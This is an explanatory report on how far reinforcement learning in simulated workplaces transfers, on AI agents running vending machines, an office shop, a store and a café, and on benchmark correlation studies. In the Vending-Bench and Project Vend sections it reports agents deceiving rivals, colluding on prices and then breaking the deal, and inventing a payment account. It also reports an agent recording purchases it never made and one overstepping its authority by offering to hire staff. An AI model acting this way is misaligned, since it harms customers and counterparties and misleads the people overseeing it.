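The clearest failure of transfer is within planning itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 solved PDDL problems from ten domains, including Blocksworld and Transport. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid. On 500 problems from two unseen domains, none were. The model mostly obeyed the new domains' rules but went in loops without getting closer to the goal.

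When the researchers removed the step numbers and brackets from the training plans without changing the actions, the model's success rate in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. They then tried reinforcement learning, using the plan checker VAL to reward plans that worked. Success in Blocksworld recovered to 92%, but the model still solved no problems in the unseen domains.

Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or many more domains might give a different result. Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan in domains with scrambled names, so a language model can acquire planning ability that isn't tied to particular words, but a small model apparently doesn't acquire it by training on ten puzzles.

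### Near transfer to other office tasks

Most of the encouraging results concern improvement on other office tasks that involve using software tools (near transfer), rather than on mathematics, science or unfamiliar puzzles (far transfer).

After its training in the computer-parts shop, GLM 4.6 improved on all four outside tests that Mehta and colleagues report. It gained 7.4 points on customer service for a different retailer, 6.8 on Toolathlon, and 4.5 and 2.0 on two tests of calling software functions. The average gain is 5.2 points, compared with 11.4 in the shop, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.45. Toolathlon is the most informative of the four because its 108 tasks include marking coursework and managing computer servers, which have little to do with selling graphics cards. The model completed 19 of these tasks on all three tries, up from 10 before training. It also took more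 steps per task, and Mehta and colleagues think it was exploring more thoroughly and checking its work.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its environments teach general skills. The study also has no comparison model trained on other tasks, so any further reinforcement learning with tools might have produced part of the gain.

Elsewhere the gains vary widely. In *WebGym* (2026), training a model with 8 billion parameters on one set of websites raised its success rate on unseen websites from 26.2% to 42.9%. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points in unfamiliar environments, with losses in some cases. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on tool-using tasks raised average scores on outside tests by about one point. A modified method achieved 2.2 to 4.3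 times that gain by giving the model cues about typical mistakes, such as changing a record without checking it first.

Some of this variation depends on what the model practises. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), skills carry over better from environments that give the agent a lot of information and require more complex planning. If so, difficult planning tasks are better training material than simple look-ups, regardless of their business value. *ToolSpace* (2026) finds that models trained on separate environments learn to write correct tool calls but not to carry a job through several programs. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained this way scored below 10 on AutomationBench, which tests long jobs that span several programs. Training designed around such jobs raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 8.2 to 45.8.

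Shen and colleagues give the best evidence of how much of what a model learns in one workplace carries over to another. They trained a model with 35 billion parameters on stock control, vehicle routing and negotiation. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.56 on new problems of these three kinds and by 0.63 on other optimisation problems, such as choosing which goods to stock on a limited budget. It rose by 0.24 on problems that called for a different kind of decision and by 0.16 on problems that restricted what the agent could look up. Dividing by the 0.56 gain gives transfer ratios of about 1.1 for the other optimisation problems and 0.4 and 0.3 for the two more distant kinds.

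Training had little room to improve the model's mathematics. Before training, the model scored 0.962 on five kinds of optimisation problem when the researchers wrote them out in full and asked for the answer. It scored only 0.231 when it had to act on the same information step by step in a simulated workplace, and 0.204 when it also had to find the information. Training raised these last two scores to 0.875 and 0.815. In one task that ran for seven periods, the untrained model spent 27 of the 29 units in its budget during the first three and scored zero. The trained model began by noting that it needed to plan across all seven, and it got full marks. The model learned to make a budget last, which is a real management skill, mainly by applying mathematics it could already do.

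The model also improved on separate tests with different tools. Its average score on function calling rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and its score for planning trips rose from 0.70 to 0.79. In a simulation of running online shops for a year, its average final balance over five runs rose from about 54,000 to 183,000. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy for the same number of steps on workplaces from an earlier project, EnvScaler. This copy also got better at planning trips, but its final balance barely changed and its function-calling score fell to 58.6. Practice in simulated workplaces therefore does not always improve a model's other abilities, even at work that also involves using tools.

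### Far transfer to mathematics and puzzles

In *AgentMercury*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) tested far transfer directly. They generated thousands of simulated companies in 14 industries and trained two models to investigate and correct problems in the companies' records. The table gives each model's scores before and after training, on tests that were not used to design the companies.

| Test | 4 billion parameters: before | After | 35 billion parameters: before | After |
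|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 12.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 45.9 | 56.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2026) | 28.5 | 35.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.6 | 44.0 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Scientific computing (SciCode) | 22.6 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 76.5 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 85.0 |

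After the smaller model was trained on sales records and support tickets, its score in a maths competition rose by ten points, three times its gain on office tasks. This makes it doubtful that the model learned mathematics from office work. It may instead have learned to finish its answers within the token limit, which would raise its score on any test that needs long reasoning, even if it reasoned no better than before. Jeong and Yoon limited the model to about 32,000 tokens in the maths tests, and its training had penalised it for answers that ran out of space.

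The larger model had four times as much room, but it was already near the maximum score on the same competition and gained only 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. It could improve more at programming, where it gained 4.7 points, so some of the far transfer may be real. But Jeong and Yoon did not train a comparison model on anything other than office work, so their results can't show whether the office work caused the gains.

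Games have produced similar results. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been through the usual later training, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight tests of mathematics and other academic reasoning. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games reached only 39.7. Poker rewards working out the average outcome of a bet, and Liu and colleagues found examples of the same calculation in the model's later maths answers. They also found the model going through cases one at a time, as it had learned to do in the games. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

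Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer an explanation for such gains. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time, then tested them on all six subjects. Training on other subjects improved the models' results in mathematics, programming and science, but results on logic puzzles, predicting what code will do, and questions about tables improved much only with training on that same subject.

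Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model reads so much mathematics, code and science in its initial training that almost any reinforcement learning can draw out the abilities it already has in those subjects. They cite experiments in which even random or wrong rewards raised maths scores, particularly in the Qwen family. Jeong and Yoon's models are from this family, as are those with the largest gains in Liu and colleagues' study. A rise in maths scores after office training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the office work.

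Subjects a model has not trained on make a better test. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. This resembles scheduling, since both involve assigning things to places under constraints. Three other models with 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or on science and related subjects, scored at most 1 out of 100 on these puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on these puzzles and five other subjects, scored 39.4.

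Giving a model many attempts at the same problem also helps to separate new ability from ability that was already there. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts will probably solve it at least once in 64 attempts, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ is about 96%. Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes it far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern for their smaller model on competition mathematics, where the untrained version matched the trained one at 64 attempts. But on zebra puzzles, training let the model solve puzzles that it couldn't solve before.

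Training a model on one skill can also make it worse at others. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on maths problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The copy trained mostly on hard problems scored higher in competition maths (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on a basic programming test (73.1% against 82.3%).

Frontier laboratories already train their models heavily on mathematics and programming, so training on office work has less hidden ability to bring out. It probably improves these models' mathematics and programming only slightly beyond what they already gain from that training, even where a study of a small model shows a large gain.

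### Thousands of workplaces or one industry at a time

These experiments are small compared with what some companies have in mind. Mechanize was set up to simulate everything people do at work, including coordinating with others and changing priorities after an interruption. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025), its founders compare reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to train a model separately for each task to get the best results. GPT-3, trained on a huge variety of text, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. The founders accept that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalises poorly, but they expect that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new work.

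Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years to do them without a break. A laboratory using a thousand times as much computing power would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, if its model made as many attempts at each task as R1 did. They put the likely figure at around 10,000 years. To produce so many tasks, they propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, so that a program can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's.

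The Decoder reports that Mechanize also appeals to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods relying on data and computing power eventually beat methods that people design by hand. Recent progress offers some support. Kourabi and Patel write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and they attribute major gains to additional reinforcement learning. This is evidence for large-scale reinforcement learning, but not much evidence about office work. Cheng and colleagues' results support the argument for variety more directly, because training on all six subjects together did about as well on each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better.

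The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written for many different reasons, whereas someone has to build each simulated workplace, and a generator tends to repeat itself. Jeong and Yoon's companies all share ten core tools, for looking up employees, sending emails and so on. About 8% of their tasks are worded almost the same as another task, usually one at a different company. A thousand generated workplaces may therefore offer much less variety than a thousand real ones.

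Barnett and colleagues expect models that rebuild software to become very good at completing complex software projects, but doubt that this alone would make them competent at high-level management or at planning outside software. They see rebuilding software as a step toward some later training method.

Sceptics can point out that laboratories buy training environments industry by industry, which would be a waste if skill in one industry carried over well to the next. Microsoft's *Echoverse* illustrates this targeted approach with twelve training worlds for agents that operate computers. Two of them drill the agent in a single type of on-screen control, such as a date picker, whereas a person who has booked a flight can usually book a hotel without such training. Microsoft argues for making worlds realistic and aiming them at skills that agents lack, rather than just building more of them.

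But these purchases fit both views. A laboratory that followed Mechanize's plan would also buy environments from every industry, because the plan depends on variety. It might also buy them to make a model more reliable. If training in other industries already let a model handle 80% of insurance claims correctly, a laboratory might still pay for an insurance environment to reach 95%. Measuring whether each new industry takes less training than the last would distinguish the two views, but records of purchases don't include that information.

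### An experiment that could decide

A laboratory could test this with a model that has already had heavy training in mathematics and programming, so that little hidden ability remains to be brought out. It would train four copies on the same number of office tasks with the same computing power, drawing the tasks from one industry for the first copy, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and 1,000 for the fourth. It would use the same computing power to train a fifth copy on more mathematics and programming. It would also train a sixth on the office tasks with random rewards, to reveal gains that come from any training at all.

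The laboratory would then test each copy in an industry that none of them had practised, such as hospital administration. It would also train a separate copy directly on hospital administration to measure the possible gain. Suppose direct training raises the score by 20 points and training in one other industry raises it by 3. The transfer ratio for one industry is then 0.15. This ratio is fairer than most because both figures come from the same test. If training in 1,000 other industries raised the score by 16 points, the ratio would be 0.8 and Mechanize would be largely right about work. If it raised the score by only 4, laboratories would have to keep buying environments for each industry.

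That part of the experiment tests only near transfer. To test far transfer, all the copies would also attempt puzzles that people wrote after the training finished, with plenty of room for their answers. Office work would count as a source of general ability if the copies that practised it beat the copy with random rewards, and as a particularly good source if they also beat the copy that did more mathematics and programming. The result would be relevant to the research group Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" explanations of why scores on different tests rise together.

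Outside researchers could run a small version of this experiment now, because Jeong and Yoon have released their companies. They could train three copies of a model, on one, four and 13 of the 14 industries, and test all three on an industry none of them trained on. They would have to write new tools and tasks for the test, because the shared tools and repeated wording would otherwise make the transfer look stronger than it is.

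## How well can current AI systems manage a business or a project?

Shen and colleagues found that training a model in simulated workplaces can make it much better at running a simulated shop. Since 2025, other groups have put models in charge of whole businesses, some simulated and some with real stock, customers and staff. These experiments measure how well AI manages now, and they help show whether an AI manager improves because the underlying general model is better or because engineers have added software and rules made for the job.

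### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI behaves in business, ran most of these experiments. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson, began in 2025 with *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which a model runs a single vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, against $844 for the one person who tried it. Its runs varied widely, however. In one, it tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived, decided to close the business, and reported the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

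Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The vending machine still costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, orders from them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, others deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Each model's score is its bank balance on the last day, averaged over five runs.

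GPT-6 Astra held the Vending-Bench 2 record before the model releases of November 2026, with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. The record has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. At the current rate, models would need almost five more years to reach that figure. But GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 equals about five months of progress at that rate, so the projection may be unreliable.

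The best agents keep working at the same pace all year and find low prices by bargaining persistently or looking for another supplier. Some agents have also raised their balances through misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models deceived others to win. Opus 4.8 joined fewer price-fixing agreements than its predecessors and otherwise behaved far better, but performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model moved back towards the old behaviour. In a competitive version of the test, several agents run machines in the same place and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Part of a higher score can therefore come from misconduct instead of better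 management, and price fixing would be illegal for a real firm.

The simulation also leaves out most of what makes management hard. The agent has no staff, nobody disputes its goal, and it has no reason to care about its reputation after the last day.

### A real shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and dealt with customers on the workplace chat program Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

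Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused to sell dangerous things, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to pay into an account that it had made up. It sold metal cubes, a craze among the staff, for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A drink that cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3 would earn 60 cents at full price, but lose 15 cents at the discounted price of $2.25. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

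Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It blamed the failures partly on poor tools and on training that makes Claude too willing to please, and it expected better tools and better general models to help. In the second phase, Claudius ran on better models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also received software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

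Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared at its AI store, which opened branches in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of the store's weekly results that shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded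 that the shop may have made money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so Cash was badly placed to catch Claudius's mistakes. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful because it had a separate job.

Required procedures were among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic.

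Claudius still handled unfamiliar situations badly. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer, though it had no authority to employ anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, another employee persuaded Claudius that a man called Mihir had been elected chief executive. *Wall Street Journal* reporters, whom Anthropic invited to test the system, talked it into giving away its inventory.

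Petersson was more positive by June 2026. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says he doesn't think humans could run the office machine much better. That is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate that, in simulation, a strong human strategy would earn several times what the best models do. An office machine may be an easier business, with friendly customers and no dishonest suppliers. It is also a small one. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000.

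### Shops and cafés with staff

Petersson says that AI does better the simpler the operation is, and the company's larger ventures support this. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month and that an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, received $100,000 and a credit card to run the business and manage its two employees. Luna chose the stock, designed the brand, set the opening hours and hired the staff after about 20 interviews. The shop, Andon Market, sells candles, books, games and prints.

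The account held $61,186 after five months, according to *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a report in the Russian news magazine Profile.ru. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate, who found no other customers in the store on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to order a root beer from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter, and Luna mistook his order for a lollipop. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

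A café in Stockholm followed in April, with a Gemini-powered agent called Mona in charge and people making the coffee. Mona began well. It read the lease, listed tasks in order of urgency, including food registration and a deadline for a $13,000 deposit, and was advertising for baristas within days. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also reports that it sold a customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. The café took more than $4,000 in its first 14 days.

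Mona managed the café's stock less well. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Unlike a classical planner, Mona had plenty of general knowledge about eggs and cafés, but it had not checked what was in this kitchen, which a new barista would learn by looking around.

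The café's early sales did not last. PBS's *The barista is human* reports that a few weeks after opening, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of about $21,000. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

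Andon Labs has also tested whether models can come up with their own business ideas. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses that AI agents devised and run, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up. So far, the businesses have made 12 sales in total, and ten have had no customers. All 15 have lost money, for a combined loss of $2,742.

These losses are limited evidence that AI agents manage businesses badly, because nobody gave a person the same shop and budget for comparison. Five months' rent on Andon Market comes to $37,500, and many human shopkeepers would lose money in their first six months there. The agents' individual decisions are more informative, because a competent person might also have failed to make the café profitable but would not have ordered the eggs.

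### Supervising people and other agents

Luna's handling of its staff is the most closely documented case of a language model supervising people. The agent wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened but then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged extra training.

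Luna recognised the pattern only after someone at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. According to Profile.ru, it first recommended a formal warning. The Andon Labs manager replied that there had already been several formal conversations in person, and asked Luna whether the job was really right for this employee. Petersson admits that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. The August 2026 headlines about an AI firing a worker therefore overstated Luna's role.

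Luna remained lenient when running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, after the dismissal, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he also said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a stray coaster and asked him to pick it up, and he sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended.

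Luna's authority is limited in other ways. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so Luna cannot take away anyone's livelihood on its own. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and schedules, and asking its "Board" when tools break or it is unsure about strategy. If Ruth, the imaginary hotel manager, worked this way, the owners would decide whether to close the restaurant, the question that took up the largest part of her week.

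Seymour Cash is a single case of an agent supervising another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent divides the work among several others and checks what they return. This scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every way of organising several agents did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents that worked separately without checks multiplied errors about 17 times compared with a single agent, but a coordinator reduced this to about four times.

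A coordinator is therefore worth adding when the work divides easily into separate tasks, which is also why the merchandise agent helped Claudius more than the chief executive did. The work of running a business rarely divides that easily. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists from *Fortune* gave their shopping requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent. Vendo had to handle dozens of requests at once, and it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

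### Projects and office tasks

Researchers have tested project management mostly in short, self-contained pieces. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software firm with chat, shared files, a code repository and a project tracker, and uses language models to play the agent's coworkers. In one task, the agent has to move unfinished jobs into the next work period, tell the people responsible, run a program that measures how thoroughly the firm tests its code, upload a report and revise it after comments from a simulated manager.

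Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 10 of the 28 project-management tasks, compared with 21 of 69 in software engineering, 1 of 12 in finance and none of 15 in administration. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added in 2025, completed 11 of the 28. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the comparison between kinds of work is more useful than the scores. Project management was one of the easier categories, probably because much of it was keeping a tracker up to date.

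The agents' mistakes were often social. In one case, a simulated colleague told the agent whom to speak to next, but the agent treated the task as finished and never contacted that person. In another, the agent could not find the right person in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. Managing simulated colleagues is also easier than managing real ones, because simulated colleagues have no careers, grudges or competing deadlines.

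OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers more kinds of manager. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, including project management specialists, financial managers, general and operations managers, and supervisors of shop staff and of police. A task might require a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and took a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Across all occupations, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

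That is rapid progress on the documents that managers produce, which are only a small part of managing. The instructions state what the client wants and come with the relevant files. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions by leaving out details such as where in the files to look and how to approach the problem. At Ruth's hotel, such a task could be writing the monthly report to the owners or a memo on whether to close the restaurant. It would not include walking around the building to find out what belongs in the memo, persuading the chef, or dealing with the consequences of the decision a year later. The main comparison also used only five tasks per occupation, too few to draw strong conclusions about any one kind of manager.

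### Better models or better equipment

The experiments differ a good deal in how well they separate the model's contribution from that of the tools and rules around it.

| Change | Was the model different? | Were the tools or rules different? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2: from $8,018 (Opus 4.6) to $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes | No | Training on similar simulations; less scrupulous conduct |
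| Project Vend: from losses to steady profits | Yes | Yes: customer records, visible costs, compulsory price checks | Customers tired of asking for discounts; a laser etching machine made some metal cubes profitable |
| Andon Market: leniency about lateness continued | Yes | Not in any way that helped | Staff at the lab also dealt with the employee |
| Andon Market: Luna recognised the pattern of lateness | No | Yes: a person told it to look up its own policy | Leading question before it recommended dismissal |
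| GDPval: from 47.6% to 83% | Yes | Little | Training on office documents |

Vending-Bench 2 gives the best evidence for general progress, because every model has the same tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra reached nearly twice the balance of a model from earlier in the same year, and it also made large advances on unfamiliar games. But a higher balance doesn't necessarily reflect greater general ability, because laboratories may train on simulated businesses, or on other simulated work that carries over to them, as it did for Shen and colleagues. The newest model is also not always the best manager. The results for Opus 4.8 show that a developer can improve a model's conduct and lower its profits in the same release.

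Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so Project Vend doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Testing the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would have separated their effects. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the procedures. This is plausible because Claudius could already explain why the discount was a bad idea, but nothing made it act on that explanation a week later.

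The added tools were specific to shops but ordinary. Human shopkeepers also use customer records, cost lists and checklists, and Anthropic did not train a special model for the job. A general model with ordinary business software was enough to run a small shop at a profit among mostly friendly customers. This suggests that most of the skill in routine management comes from general AI progress, and that the structure around the model mainly makes that skill reliable. The structure adds economic capability but very little general capability, since a list of drink costs doesn't improve Claude's performance on other tasks.

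Across the real businesses, the agents lose track of their own decisions over weeks or months and give in too easily to whoever is talking to them. Memory is a general ability, so improving it would help with many other kinds of work. The tendency to give in is partly temperament, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude as a helpful assistant, and developers could change it without making the model more intelligent. Petersson says developers are already training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and he worries about what such models would do if they had the power to fire people.

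If models could build and maintain the tools and rules that structure their work, it would be harder to distinguish general skill from job-specific engineering. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own planning software while learning unfamiliar games. Luna similarly wrote an attendance policy, but a person had to remind it that the policy existed.

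## Do general capability and success at paid work rise together?

GPT-6 Astra set a record on Vending-Bench 2 and also made a large advance on unfamiliar games. When a developer releases a new frontier model, its scores usually rise in mathematics, programming and office work together. Success at paid work is a good sign of general capability if a single underlying ability causes these gains, but a much weaker sign if developers are improving many separate abilities over the same years.

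### One factor behind many tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if one does not help predict the other, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

Forty tests have 780 pairwise correlations, which principal component analysis can summarise. The analysis uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. The second is the weighted sum that best captures the remaining differences, and so on. If every test has a positive weight in the first component, researchers often call it a general factor, because a model that ranks high on it tends to do well on all the tests.

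How much a general factor explains depends on the correlations. Take K tests and rescale each so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The total variance is then K. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise the method could increase the spread just by making every weight larger. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, each test gets the same weight, 1/√K. The tests' own variances add 1/K each to the variance of the weighted sum, which makes 1. Each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs adds r/K, which makes (K − 1)r. The first component's share of the total is therefore

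(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.68 give a share of (1 + 9 × 0.68) / 10, or 71%, compared with 10% for ten unrelated tests. With a very large number of tests, the share is close to r, the correlation between them.

The figure of 0.68 comes from Epoch AI, which measured how similarly pairs of tests rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as one in maths and one in programming. A model's rank on a programming test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as its rank on another maths test does. Epoch relies on this agreement for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 tests into one score per model.

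Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. By the formula, half the variance corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5, which is lower than in the pairwise comparison. The two analyses used different sets of tests and models, and for the component analysis Epoch had to estimate missing scores from similar models' scores.

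The second component was much weaker, barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, including two on operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-ranked models on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

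TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm whose tasks include project management, had the largest weight of any test in the second component but wasn't among the twelve with the most weight in the first. General capability, measured this way, may therefore predict performance on office work less well than performance on science questions or programming, although the estimated scores make this uncertain.

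### Separating ability from age

In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Correlations between AI tests have a similar problem. Suppose two old models score 10 and 20 in mathematics and 20 and 10 in bookkeeping, while two new ones score 80 and 90 in mathematics and 90 and 80 in bookkeeping. The correlation across all four models is 0.96. But within each generation, the model that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in bookkeeping, a correlation of −1, so the 0.96 would badly mislead someone choosing between the two new models.

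Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of its tests covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Comparing models of similar age reduces the problem. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by period and analysed four tests within each period: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The last column of the table shows what the formula above predicts from the average correlation.

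| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 93% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

In human intelligence testing, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer suggests that models improved uniformly while developers were mainly making them larger, and began to specialise when reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models were especially good at problems that need a long search, such as competition mathematics, while other models were better at recalling a broad range of facts.

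The last row is very weak evidence for this. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer says that so few models cannot confirm a second factor. The tests were also becoming too easy. When every model scores above 90%, most of the remaining differences are noise, and noise lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

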